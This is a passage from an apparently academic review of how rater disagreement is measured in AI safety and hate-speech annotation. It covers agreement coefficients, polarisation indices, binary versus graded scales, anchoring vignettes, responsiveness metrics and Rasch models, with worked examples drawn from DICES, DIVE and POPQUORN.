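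The explanation does hold under Krippendorff's ordinal distance, which depends on how many ratings lie between two points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 92% of the ratings are either 1 or 2, so those two points are far apart. A disagreement between 1 and 2 then counts about 61% as much as one between 1 and 5, compared with 6% under the interval distance. Disagreements between 1 and 2 can therefore lower ordinal alpha a great deal while AC2 stays high.

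GPT-4o has the same share of lowest ratings as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a disagreement between a 1 and a 2 lowers alpha about as much for both models. Yet alpha is 0.936 for GPT-4o and 0.360 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the skew nor the one-step pattern can account for that difference alone.

Refusals may be the missing factor. On the five-point scale, two ratings drawn at random from all of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings would match 80% of the time. The reported exact agreement is 64%, but annotators who rated the same responses should not match less often than random draws. If default refusals counted as a separate level below 1, as they did in the paper's charts of disagreement, random draws would match only 60% of the time, and 64% would make sense. GPT-4o's high alpha would then partly reflect agreement about which responses were refusals, a much easier judgment than how severe a harm is.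 Calculating alpha without the refusals would show whether this is the case.

### Telling a split from a spread

Agreement coefficients summarise a dataset, but a designer often needs to know which items divided the raters and how. Zhang and Çöltekin note that researchers commonly use entropy for unordered categories. Entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread across the answers, ignoring their order. For graded ratings they use the variance, which depends on how far apart the ratings are and assumes equal steps between grades.

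Neither measure reliably separates two opposed camps from a wide spread of opinion. Statistical tests for two peaks exist, but Zhang and Çöltekin consider them unstable with only about five ratings per item. They propose an opposition index instead:

opposition index = 2 · min(P_low, P_high) · (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of ratings in the low, middle and high parts of the scale. On a 0-to-4 scale, 0 and 1 are low, 2 is the middle, and 3 and 4 are high. On a three-point scale, each part is a single answer. The index is 0 if either end is empty and 1 if half the ratings are low and half are high.

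The table below applies these measures to four hypothetical items with ten ratings each. The last column, nDFU (normalised distance from unimodality), measures how far a second peak rises above the ratings beside it, relative to the main peak.

| Ratings | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Opposition index | nDFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| five 0s, five 4s | 1.00 | 4.44 | 1.00 | 1 |
| five 1s, five 3s | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1 |
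| two of each score | 2.32 | 2.22 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 2.12 | 1.33 | 0.36 | 0 |

The opposition index is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 for the polarised item with five 0s and five 4s, and 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36 for the spread-out item in the last row. Variance would rank that spread-out item above the one split between 1s and 3s, and entropy would rank it above both polarised items. The index ranks both polarised items first, but it gives them the same score, although one group is split between "slightly harmful" and "very harmful" and the other between no harm and the most severe harm. It also gives 0.64 to ratings with no peaks. Reporting the variance alongside the index distinguishes the two polarised items, and a histogram shows whether the ratings have peaks.

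These statistics don't work on binary labels. There is no middle answer, so the opposition index is just twice the minority's share. The nDFU is always 0, even for a five-to-five split, because it registers a second peak only when a less common answer lies between the two peaks.

### Polarisation that no grouping explains

When an item divides its raters, researchers often ask next which groups the raters belong to. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether grouping raters can always explain the division. For each item, they looked for any group of at least three raters whose own ratings had an nDFU of 0, whether or not the group shared a known trait such as age or gender. If even the least polarised group had an nDFU above 0, they called what remained "inherent polarisation", meaning that no grouping of those raters could explain it.

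Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found no unexplained polarisation in either DICES sample. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, they checked every possible group of raters, but many comments still had polarisation that no group explained. They suspect that five raters per comment are too few to include the groups that would explain it. They also describe DICES as less polarised, perhaps because its chatbots had already been trained to avoid unsafe replies.

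The contrast is weaker evidence about the content than it seems. The test used one DICES question, about racial bias, with three possible answers. Any seven raters who choose among three answers must include three who chose the same one, and such a trio has an nDFU of 0. DICES has at least 60 raters per conversation, so it could hardly have produced any other result. The figure also stayed at 0 in samples of as few as five DICES raters, which is more informative. But the two datasets differ in the question, the number of answers and the kind of content, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters.

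Pooling comments does not make up for having too few raters per comment. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, each group's pooled ratings have two peaks, and the difference between the groups disappears. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos conclude that 20 raters per comment are usually enough to attribute polarisation to groups, but Kumar and colleagues had only five.

### Mistakes to look for in a report

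Comparing coefficients across formats is an easy mistake to make. A team with an ordinal alpha of 0.82 doesn't necessarily have more consistent raters than a team with a binary alpha of 0.53. The two raters of the four replies produced both values with the same scores. Hayes and Krippendorff write that alpha is fully comparable across types of scale, but this is true only of its fixed points: 1 always means perfect agreement, and 0 always means agreement no better than chance.

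Papers also often report alpha without stating the distance function. R Documentation's *calculate Krippendorff's alpha reliability coefficient* describes a widely available function that lists "nominal" first among its methods, and R functions written this way normally default to the first option. A low alpha reported for a five-point scale without further explanation may therefore have been calculated with the nominal distance. Even "ordinal alpha" can be ambiguous, because some software defaults to squared differences for ordinal data instead of Krippendorff's ordinal distance. When ratings are as skewed as those for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the choice of distance function could affect alpha more than the raters' behavior does.

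Verbal labels add a false sense of precision. Many papers use the Landis–Koch scale, in which a kappa above 0.41 is "moderate" and one above 0.61 is "substantial". Caban points out that the scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. In the example with ten disagreements per 100 items, agreement would be "substantial" or "fair" depending on how many items were unsafe.

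Numerical thresholds are useful only if the report also gives the uncertainty. Krippendorff sets 0.8 as the level for reliable conclusions and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative ones, and Caban proposes at least 0.7 for safety scoring. Hayes and Krippendorff reported an alpha of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimated a 1% chance that the true value was below 0.7 and a 95% chance that it was below 0.8, so the same data would pass the 0.7 threshold and almost certainly fail the 0.8 threshold. These thresholds also assume that raters ought to agree, so they suit trained raters better than crowd raters.

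## What happens when the same content is labelled in two formats

Researchers can compare formats on the same content in three ways. The easiest is to recode existing ordinal ratings into two categories. The raters and their judgements stay the same, so any change in measured disagreement comes from the reduction to two categories or from the statistic. But recoding can't show how those raters would have answered a yes-or-no question.

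To test whether the rating format changes disagreement, researchers have to give different formats to comparable groups of raters, ideally by assigning raters at random. If raters then disagree more within one group than another, and chance is an unlikely explanation, the format caused the difference. Researchers can also compare labels from different kinds of rater, such as trained raters' safe-or-unsafe labels and a crowd's ratings from 0 to 4. This shows how much the two labelling processes differ in practice, but not whether the raters or the format caused the difference.

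### Recoding two datasets

Cai and Zafarani were studying when raters' demographic details help a classifier. They used one procedure to recode the dataset in which disagreement rose and another for the dataset in which it fell.

Raters in the Measuring Hate Speech project marked comments as non-hateful, unclear or hateful. Cai and Zafarani deleted the "unclear" ratings, and median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its three-class value. In POPQUORN, they merged ratings of 1 and 2 into "non-offensive" and 3, 4 and 5 into "offensive". Ratings fell on both sides of that cut-off for 74.8% of comments, and disagreement rose for 59.7%.

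Cai and Zafarani attribute the difference to the treatment of the middle answers. If one rater says "non-hateful" and another says "unclear", deleting the second rating removes the disagreement. In 43.3% of the hate-speech test comments with any disagreement, raters split only between "unclear" and one other answer. In POPQUORN, the cut-off is between 2 and 3, so two ratings one point apart can become opposite labels. Of the comments with ratings on both sides of the cut-off, 64.3% had at least one 2 and one 3. That doesn't prove that most opposite labels come from ratings one point apart, because a comment with eight or nine ratings can contain a 2 and a 3 along with several 1s and 5s.

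The averages also show a smaller loss than the 7.7% figure does. Mean disagreement fell by 15% in the training set, from 0.265 to 0.226, and by about half in the test set, from 0.169 to 0.081. Cai and Zafarani do not say whether they took the median over comments or over the 1,400 random splits of the data they analysed. The binary test set has an average of only 1.22 ratings per comment, so at least 78% of its comments have a single rating and cannot show disagreement.

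Deleting "unclear" answers can even create disagreement. Suppose that eight of ten raters call a comment unclear, one calls it hateful and one calls it non-hateful. After the deletion, only the two raters who disagree remain. Whether deletion is reasonable depends on what "unclear" meant to the raters. Little is lost if they were declining to judge, but if they meant that the comment was a borderline case, the deletion removes the judgements that a study of disagreement most needs.

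### How much of the change comes from the measure

Cai and Zafarani measured disagreement with normalised entropy, which is entropy divided by the maximum possible for the number of answer options. That maximum is 1 bit for two options, 1.58 for three and 2.32 for five. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, so it scores 1 on a two-point scale, 0.63 on a three-point scale and 0.43 on a five-point scale.

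The table shows how this affects four hypothetical comments, each with ten ratings from 1 to 5 that are recoded the same way as in POPQUORN. The last column gives scaled disagreement based on the distance between ratings.

| Ratings | Normalised entropy, before and after | Distance-based disagreement, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| five 2s, five 3s | 0.43, 1 | 0.125, 0.5 |
| five 1s, five 5s | 0.43, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
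| five 1s, five 2s | 0.43, 0 | 0.125, 0 |
| two of each rating | 1, 0.97 | 0.4, 0.48 |

For the comment with five 1s and five 5s, normalised entropy more than doubles, although the raters were already as far apart as the scale allows. The increase comes entirely from the smaller divisor.

The same correction applies to the published averages. Multiplying each one by its maximum converts it back into bits.

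| Training set | Normalised entropy, before and after | Entropy in bits, before and after | Share of entropy kept | Share needed for the normalised score to rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.265, 0.226 | 0.42, 0.23 | 54% | 63% |
| POPQUORN | 0.522, 0.573 | 1.21, 0.57 | 47% | 43% |

Disagreement measured in bits fell in both datasets, and by slightly more in POPQUORN. The normalised score still rose in POPQUORN because recoding five answers to two raises the score if more than 43% of the entropy remains, whereas recoding three answers to two requires more than 63%. Merging answers can never increase a comment's entropy, so POPQUORN's average rise comes entirely from dividing by a smaller number.

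How the middle of the scale is treated still affects which disagreements remain. It may also produce a real rise in disagreement on a measure that accounts for the distance between ratings, as it does for the comment split between 2s and 3s. Cai and Zafarani report no distance-based figures, so their results don't show whether disagreement would rise in this way across POPQUORN as a whole.

In a survey about replies to hate speech, *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) reports generally low agreement, with the highest Cohen's kappa, 0.348, for the correction of factual errors. Merging the scale's higher values into one category and its lower values into another raised agreement on nearly every dimension, but not on that one. The researchers suspected that annotators had treated all the positive options as equivalent, and all the negative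 options as equivalent. The result is consistent with that explanation, but merging also counts different neighbouring answers as matches when annotators do distinguish between them.

### Asking comparable raters different questions

A small Maltese pilot comes closer to an experiment. In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) divided 24 people, mostly academics and students, into two groups of 12 balanced by age and gender. Both groups judged the same 15 newspaper comments about migration. The researchers do not say whether they assigned people at random.

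One group of annotators read the definition of hate speech in the Maltese Criminal Code and decided whether each comment met it. The other group instead said whether each comment was positive, negative or neutral, whether it targeted an individual or a group, and how it expressed its attitude, with options such as insult, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. If the comment made a suggestion, they also said whether it called for violence. The researchers then converted each annotator's answers into a binary label. They expected hate speech to be a negative comment that targeted a minority and contained a suggestion or a threat.

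| | Direct yes-or-no question | Label derived from several questions |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa, as published | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Randolph's kappa, as published | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The two rows of kappas are probably swapped, because Fleiss' kappa is listed as higher than Randolph's in both columns. With two possible answers, Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at 50% and Fleiss' kappa sets it at 50% or more, so Fleiss' kappa can't be higher. Applying Randolph's formula to the percentages gives 0.54 and 0.69, so the values of Fleiss' kappa are probably 0.48 and 0.58. Assimakopoulos and colleagues describe a rise from "moderate" to "substantial" agreement, but with the rows corrected, both values of Fleiss' kappa are moderate and the gain shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10.

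The corrected values also suggest that the two procedures had different thresholds for hate speech. If hate speech was the rarer label, the first group applied it to about a third of the comments, while about a quarter counted as hate speech under the derived labels. The procedures in effect used two definitions, one from the criminal code and one that the researchers built from the answers.

Deriving the label this way may account for some of the extra agreement. The second group agreed least about how a comment expressed its negative attitude, and many of those disputes do not affect the derived label. If one annotator ticks "insult" and another ticks "stereotyping", neither answer makes the comment hate speech. The difference between the groups could also depend heavily on which comments the researchers chose, since there were only 15.

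The pilot gives some support for breaking a difficult judgement into narrower questions. The levels of its scheme are a series of questions with unordered answers, and no annotator graded how hateful a comment was, so the pilot is not evidence about ordinal scales.

### The missing experiment

A search found no experiments that randomly assign comparable raters to either a binary or an ordinal question about AI safety. The search did not cover survey research, which may have relevant experiments on other subjects.

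A simple experiment could randomly split one rater pool in half and have both halves judge the same chatbot replies with the same instructions, one half as safe or unsafe and the other from 0 to 4. Researchers could then compare the share of "unsafe" answers in the first half with the share of ratings at or above each cut-off in the second. If 30% of the binary answers were "unsafe", and 55%, 32%, 15% and 6% of the graded ratings were at or above 1, 2, 3 and 4, the raters' threshold for "unsafe" would be close to a rating of 2. Comparing the halves item by item would show whether the same replies cause disagreement in both formats.

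*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares what it calls coarse and fine-grained feedback on AI-generated images, but it does not fill this gap. The coarse feedback was a binary label that the researchers derived by averaging ratings from 1 to 4. Nine people rated each of about 5,000 images for how well it suited a purpose such as a phone background. AI models supplied the fine-grained feedback, which consisted of separate scores for attributes such as "distorted", "bright" and "disturbing", and for how well the image matched its prompt.

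Collins and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of feedback. The model trained on coarse labels predicted people's ratings of new images better. In a second test, the researchers defined a good image by three attributes, and a model that learned those attributes did better than one that saw only the overall verdict. When they gave it other attributes, its performance dropped sharply. The study therefore tests how many qualities to ask about, and which ones, rather than how many points to put on a scale. It also did not measure how much raters disagreed under each kind of feedback.

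Its timings are still useful for deciding whether to add questions to a form. Annotators comparing pairs of images took 53 seconds on average to give an overall preference. Judging the eight image attributes took 13 to 56 seconds each and 186 seconds in total, about three and a half times as long as the overall preference. For "disturbing", the attribute closest to safety, 83% of answers were "unsure".

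### Trained raters and a crowd

Rastogi and colleagues (2024) compared the trained raters' safe-or-unsafe labels for the DIVE images with the crowd's 0-to-4 ratings. They first reduced each group's answers to one label per prompt-image pair. For the trained raters, they used the most common answer, discarded five pairs where it was "unsure", and counted seven ties as unsafe. For the crowd, they kept the higher of each person's two scores (harm to themselves and harm to others), then used the most common value.

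They then moved a cut-off along the crowd's scale and calculated two rates at each point. The rate of disagreement is the share of crowd-flagged pairs that the trained raters had labelled safe. The rate of occurrence is the share of pairs the trained raters labelled unsafe that the crowd also flagged. Raising the cut-off can only lower the rate of occurrence. The rate of disagreement should also fall if the crowd keeps its highest scores for pairs that the trained raters also consider unsafe.

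A cut-off of 0 counts every pair as flagged, so the rate of disagreement at that cut-off is the share of pairs that the trained raters labelled safe. That share was about 76%, because a majority vote of the trained raters labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe (Rastogi et al., 2025). The 2024 paper plots the rates at the other cut-offs but doesn't give their values in the text.

The paper also does not state the cut-off at which 25% of images were safe to most trained raters but unsafe to the crowd. The gap is large whatever the cut-off was. Even if the crowd had also flagged every image that the trained raters labelled unsafe, the trained raters would have labelled just over half of the flagged images safe (25 of every 49).

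Disagreement was noticeably higher for images that showed bias than for violent or sexual ones. The crowd used the same form for all three, so if graded scales generally produce more flags, that would not by itself explain the difference. But the comparison needs adjusting because each type of image starts from a different level at a cut-off of 0. The trained raters and two automated classifiers all labelled 307 of the 450 bias pairs safe, compared with 115 of the 300 sexual pairs and 87 of the 250 violent ones. If the trained raters alone followed the same pattern, disagreement on bias would be higher even if the crowd had flagged pairs at random. The better test is how far each curve falls from its starting level as the cut-off rises.

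How the crowd's ratings are summarised also matters. The most common answer is usually a majority when there are two main answers, but it may not be when there are five. Suppose 12 of 32 raters give an image a 0 and five raters give each of the other four scores. The most common score is 0, so the image counts as safe at every cut-off above 0, although 20 of the 32 raters saw some harm. Applying a cut-off of 1 to each rating before taking a majority vote would make the same image unsafe.

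The difference in format also affects how united each group appears. On average, 82% of the trained raters (4.09 of five) gave the most common answer, compared with 48% of the crowd raters (15.28 of about 32). Some of that gap is unavoidable, because five raters choosing between two answers must give one of them at least three votes, while votes on a 0-to-4 scale can be split among five answers.

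Deliberately selecting contested images distorts the comparison further. Rastogi and colleagues (2024) publish the number of "unsafe" votes per pair before and after this selection. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, these votes give an estimated Krippendorff's alpha for the trained raters of about 0.79 across the original 5,219 pairs and about 0.29 across the selected 1,000. The crowd rated only the selected pairs, with a reliability of 0.25. The similarity between 0.29 and 0.25 does not show that training and a binary form made little difference, because the selection had removed much of the trained raters' agreement.

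Rater type, format, or both could explain the gap between the groups. Rastogi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that, without demographic data on the trained raters, they can't separate the effects of policy knowledge from those of lived experience. The effect of format is also hard to separate from that of rater type. A trained rater might see a mild stereotype, judge that the policy permits it, and answer "safe", but give the same image a 2 if asked how harmful it was. A crowd rater who gave it a 2 might also have called it safe.

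Changing the raters or the instructions can also change the labels, even when the scale stays the same. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), three pools of raters judged the same 25,500 comments on one four-point toxicity scale. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes what appears to be the same study, and reports that African American and LGBTQ raters found the comments more toxic than a control pool did. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that annotators of 400 tweets agreed more when they had written criteria. Agreement was lowest between labels made with the criteria and labels made without them.

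To separate the causes for these images, researchers would also need trained raters to label them on the 0-to-4 scale and crowd raters to label them "safe" or "unsafe". Comparing the two formats within each group would then show the effect of the format, and comparing the two groups on the same format would show the combined effect of the raters and their instructions. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the instructions, some of the crowd raters would also have to apply the written policy.

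## How raters use the points of a scale

Raters who share a format and instructions can still mean different things by the same number. For example, Mishra and colleagues list 35 crowd ratings for a DIVE image made from the prompt "stubbed toe nothing gory", including fourteen 2s and ten 3s. The raters who chose 3 may have seen more harm in the image than those who chose 2. Or both groups may have seen the same harm, and those who chose 3 may tend to give higher scores. That would be a difference in scale use, which is a rater's habits in choosing points regardless of the item.

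### Extreme and central responding

Some raters keep to the ends of a scale (extreme responding) and others to the middle (central responding). In the threshold model, an extreme responder's thresholds are close together and a central responder's outer thresholds are far apart. Suppose an extreme responder and a central responder perceive the same harm in four chatbot replies, on a range from 0 to 100. The extreme responder's thresholds are 44, 48, 52 and 56, and the central responder's are 5, 25, 75 and 95.

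| Perceived harm | 20 | 46 | 54 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme responder | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Central responder | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose one rater scores four replies 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and another scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their ratings differ by one point on every reply. Both raters average 2, so correcting for how strict each rater is would change nothing. Converting the scores to binary labels doesn't remove the disagreement either. The raters disagree about the second reply if the upper category starts at 2, and about the third if it starts at 3.

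The number of points on a scale affects how raters use it. Mishra and colleagues associate a tendency to choose central ratings with scales that have an odd number of points. A scale with an even number of points has no midpoint, so raters must lean one way, which can make them look more polarised.

As with differences in strictness, an analyst can't tell from ratings alone that habit is the cause. The same table would result if both raters had evenly spaced thresholds at 20, 40, 60 and 80, but one perceived the harm as 10, 30, 70 and 90 and the other as 30, 50, 50 and 70. More ratings from the same two people wouldn't settle which explanation is right. The analyst has to add an assumption, for example that habits stay the same across topics. Under that assumption, a rater who gives many 4s to sexual images and few to violent ones probably has a view about sexual images. But a rater who gives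 4s to everything could be doing so out of habit or because of a low tolerance for harm.

### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have the same problem when they ask people in different countries to rate their own health or political freedom. *Anchoring Vignettes*, a 2009 FAQ about one solution, explains that measurement needs a standard of comparison. Researchers can sometimes use an external standard, as when they check reported voting against public records, but no such record exists for the harmfulness of a chatbot reply.

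King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, ask respondents to rate themselves and several hypothetical people, described in short vignettes, on the same scale. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)* gives examples from a study of mobility, including Paul, who runs 20 km twice a week, and Mary, who jogs 4 km twice a week. Everyone reads the same descriptions, which serve as a common standard, so differences in how respondents rate Paul and Mary give an indication of how they use the scale.

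A safety study could use a few fixed chatbot replies as anchors. In the hypothetical example below, three raters score a mild, a moderate and a severe anchor, and then a new reply.

| Rater | Mild anchor | Moderate anchor | Severe anchor | New reply | Position of the new reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | level with the moderate anchor |
| N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | level with the moderate anchor |
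| O | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | between moderate and severe |

N and O both gave the new reply a 3. N's score matches M's once we account for the anchors, while O seems to see more harm in the reply than M does.

This reading depends on two assumptions. Each rater must use the scale in the same way for the anchors as for everything else, and all raters must perceive the anchors alike. Researchers have questioned the second assumption even for descriptions of physical health. It is harder to defend for safety, where people may disagree about the anchors for the same reasons that they disagree about the other items. If N really sees more harm than M in the moderate anchor, the correction erases that difference. Anchors that describe physical injury are probably a safer choice than anchors that rely on a stereotype. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* offers methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes.

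### What a middle answer can mean

Cai and Zafarani (2026) call the middle class of the Measuring Hate Speech label "unclear" and delete it, while Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) treat it as the middle of a three-level Likert scale on which higher values mean more severe hate speech.

The original questionnaire supports the first reading. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) reproduces its questions. The relevant one defines hate speech, asks whether the comment contains any, and offers the answers "Yes", "No" and "Unclear", in that order. The dataset's creators moved "Unclear" to the middle only when they turned the answers into numbers. In a discussion on the dataset's web page, *hatespeech 3-class column*, one of them confirms that 0 means no, 1 means unclear and 2 means yes. However, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues invited the other reading by listing this label among the corpus's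 ten ordinal labels.

Placing "unclear" between "no" and "yes" makes some sense if the answers are ordered by confidence, but not if they are ordered by severity. The same is true of "unsure". A rater might answer "unclear" to a call for mass killing because they can't tell whether it is a joke, even though they would consider it extreme if it were serious. Zhang and Çöltekin count "unclear" as halfway between no hate speech and the most severe kind when they calculate the variance of these ratings. They treat "no", "maybe" and "yes" in an offensive-language dataset the same way.

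The creator who explained the coding advises against relying on this label at all. He recommends the project's continuous score, which combines all ten questions and adjusts for each annotator.

The middle answer means something different in each of the other questions. For sentiment, it is "neutral", a real position between positive and negative. For a group's status, it is "neither superior nor inferior", which means the comment makes neither claim. For the statement that a comment calls for violence, it is "neither disagree nor agree", which could mean that the rater is undecided or that the comment only hints at violence.

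Raters have even more freedom on a harm scale without such labels. Mishra and colleagues themselves describe a rating of 2 as "moderately harmful", "slightly unsafe" and "unsafe" when presenting the stubbed-toe image.

Raters also differ in their reasons for a score. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, analysed 5,372 comments that the DIVE crowd raters left on the images. Many were about distortions, poor image quality or a mismatch between the prompt and the picture. One rater found an image distasteful because its distortions made a boy seem to be playing on the wrong side of some railings. A 2 for that image would reflect a different problem from a 2 for a mild stereotype.

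For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters gave violence as the reason for harm and four answered "not harmful". One wrote that some people could see the image as violent, although the description says the red is paint. Someone who reasons this way may choose a middle score to predict that people will disagree. The form also asked how harmful other people would find each image, which encourages such predictions. Wang and colleagues collected comments on 16.8% of the ratings, and a third of the raters left none, so the reasons behind most scores are unknown.

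### Measuring responsiveness to severity

Mishra and colleagues measure how well a rater's scores follow differences in severity, which they call responsiveness, without assuming that all raters use the scale the same way. They divide responsiveness into two abilities. A responsive rater's higher scores should go to items that are more likely to be unsafe, and unsafe items should tend to get higher scores than safe ones.

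Both tests need a binary reference that marks items as safe or unsafe. If the reference comes from trained raters, Mishra and colleagues use their individual labels rather than a majority vote. If it comes from the crowd, they exclude the rater or group under evaluation, convert the other raters' scores to safe or unsafe at each cut-off from 1 to 4, and average the four results.

The next step is to calculate the precision at each score, which is the share of items with exactly that score that the reference marks unsafe. Suppose a rater named Ruth has precisions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 at scores 0 to 4. The reference marks 60% of her 3s unsafe, but her 2s are no more likely to be marked unsafe than her 1s.

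Monotonic precision area adds up the gains in precision as the score rises. At each score, it compares the precision with the highest precision reached by each lower point:

gain at s = sum over i from 0 to s − 1 of [precision(s) − highest precision at any score from 0 to i]

At score 1, Ruth's gain is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. At score 2 it is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1, because her precision there is 0.2, which is 0.1 higher than at score 0 and the same as at score 1. At score 3 it is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3, and at score 4 it is 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.5. The gains add up to 4.0. The maximum for a 0-to-4 scale is 6, so her monotonic precision area is 4.0/6, or 0.67. If precision falls as the score rises, some terms are negative and reduce the total.

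Weighted recall area is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item has a higher score than a randomly chosen safe item. It is calculated by multiplying, for each score, the share of unsafe items that received that score by the share of safe items that received a lower one, and then adding the products. AUROC, a common measure of how well scores separate two classes, is the same probability plus half the probability of a tie.

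The table shows how Ruth and another rater, Ivan, scored 100 hypothetical items, 27 of them unsafe. Ivan gives most safe items a 0 but chooses almost at random among the other four points.

| Score | Ruth: items, unsafe items | Ruth's precision | Ivan: items, unsafe items | Ivan's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 4 | 0.1 | 60, 5 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 20, 4 | 0.2 | 10, 5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20, 4 | 0.2 | 10, 6 | 0.6 |
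| 3 | 10, 6 | 0.6 | 10, 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10, 9 | 0.9 | 10, 6 | 0.6 |

Ruth and Ivan have the same AUROC, 0.79, and similar weighted recall areas, 0.71 and 0.69. Kendall's tau, which compares the number of pairs in the right and wrong order, is slightly higher for Ivan (0.47 against 0.43). Only monotonic precision area, which is 0.33 for Ivan and twice that for Ruth, shows that his 4s mean little more than his 1s.

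Mishra and colleagues found a similar result in a simulation of 30 crowd raters and 1,000 items. When the raters gave 0 to most items and random higher scores to the severe ones, monotonic precision area dropped sharply while AUROC and Kendall's tau changed little. When the raters lowered some of their scores, monotonic precision area barely changed and the other measures fell.

Monotonic precision area still depends partly on how a rater uses the scale. A rater who gives every safe item a 0 and every unsafe item a 4 makes no mistakes and has a weighted recall area of 1, but has a monotonic precision area of only 1/6 because the rater uses only one of the possible steps. The measure also does not always reward finer distinctions. Precisions of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1 for scores 0 to 4 give the maximum of 1, although the 2s, 3s and 4s are indistinguishable, while a steady rise from 0 to 1 gives 0.83.

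Monotonic precision area also depends on how common unsafe items are. If there were three times as many safe items and Ruth scored them in the same proportions, her weighted recall area would stay at 0.71, but her monotonic precision area would fall to 0.56.

### Results for images and comments

Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to DIVE and to the toxicity survey of Kumar and colleagues. In DIVE, they compared 30 groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender, using the trained raters as the reference. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, although their weighted recall areas were comparable to those of other groups. These groups separated unsafe images from safe ones about as well as the others did, but a one-point rise in their scores was a weaker sign that the trained raters would call an image unsafe.

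This is clearest for the East Asian raters in the results for sexual images. Those results combine all raters of the same ethnicity, and the group's score for an image is the rating its members gave most often.

| Group, sexual images | Monotonic precision area | Weighted recall area |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Black | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| South Asian | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| East Asian | 0.41 | 0.66 |
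| Latinx | 0.34 | 0.62 |

East Asian raters had the highest weighted recall area and the second-lowest monotonic precision area. Latinx raters were lowest on both, though by a much wider margin on monotonic precision area.

When the rest of the crowd was the reference, the order changed, and Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd as a whole may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the trained raters' guidelines may cover them. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A group's score depends on the reference used, so researchers should not report it as a fixed quality of the group.

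The 30 groups are also small, with roughly 21 people in each, so a few extreme responders could affect the result. DIVE has about 32 crowd ratings per image, so a group's score for an image usually comes from one person.

In the toxicity survey, the other crowd raters provided the reference. Groups that considered religion important and LGBTQ+ groups had lower monotonic precision areas. When Mishra and colleagues combined monotonic precision area and weighted recall area in a harmonic mean, groups aged 18 to 24 scored highest. Across groups, AUROC and Kendall's tau correlated strongly with weighted recall area (above 0.7) but hardly correlated with monotonic precision area (below 0.1). An analyst who used only AUROC and Kendall's tau would have missed the differences between adjacent scores.

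The comparison between types of harm is less convincing. Mishra and colleagues report that the crowd was less responsive to bias than to sexual or violent content, and attribute this to bias being harder to judge objectively. But among women, the weighted recall area was almost the same for bias (0.51) as for violence (0.53). The gap was wider in monotonic precision area (0.24 for bias and 0.30 for violence), but that measure falls when unsafe items are rarer. Trained raters judged fewer of the bias images unsafe, which may account for part of the gap.

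### A low score can reflect a different view

A group may have low precision because it sees harm differently from the people who supplied the reference labels, though careless rating could produce the same numbers. For example, if a group considers a stereotype severe but the guidelines permit it, the group will give high scores to images marked "safe", which lowers its precision.

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the measures can't explain why groups differ, and they write that nobody should use them to exclude groups with low scores. When both measures are low, they recommend checking the scores and the reference on a small set of well-understood items, and considering clearer instructions. When only monotonic precision area is low, they suggest looking at the images where the score rises but precision does not. If those images reflect a distinctive view, developers can give them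 extra weight in training.

Their advice on selecting raters fits less well with this reply. They propose choosing the most responsive raters from every group, which keeps all groups represented. But if the reference comes from trained raters, this favours the members of each group who agree most with the guidelines. The data could then omit a view that most of a group holds, even though it includes raters from that group.

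### Item response models

Item response models handle differences between raters by placing everyone on a common scale of severity. The faceted Rasch model used for Measuring Hate Speech compares the chance of each answer with the chance of the answer just below it:

log(chance of answer k / chance of answer k − 1) = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for k

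A rater with a higher "severity" in this model is harder to convince that a comment is hateful. If the other terms add up to 0.5, a rater with a severity of 0 would prefer the higher of the two answers 62% of the time, compared with 38% for a rater with a severity of 1.

The model can estimate these terms separately because raters share comments. In the original project, each annotator labelled 26 comments, six of them from a common reference set. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* points out that, under this model, raters with very different severities should give different answers. The quality check is therefore whether each rater is consistent, not whether raters agree.

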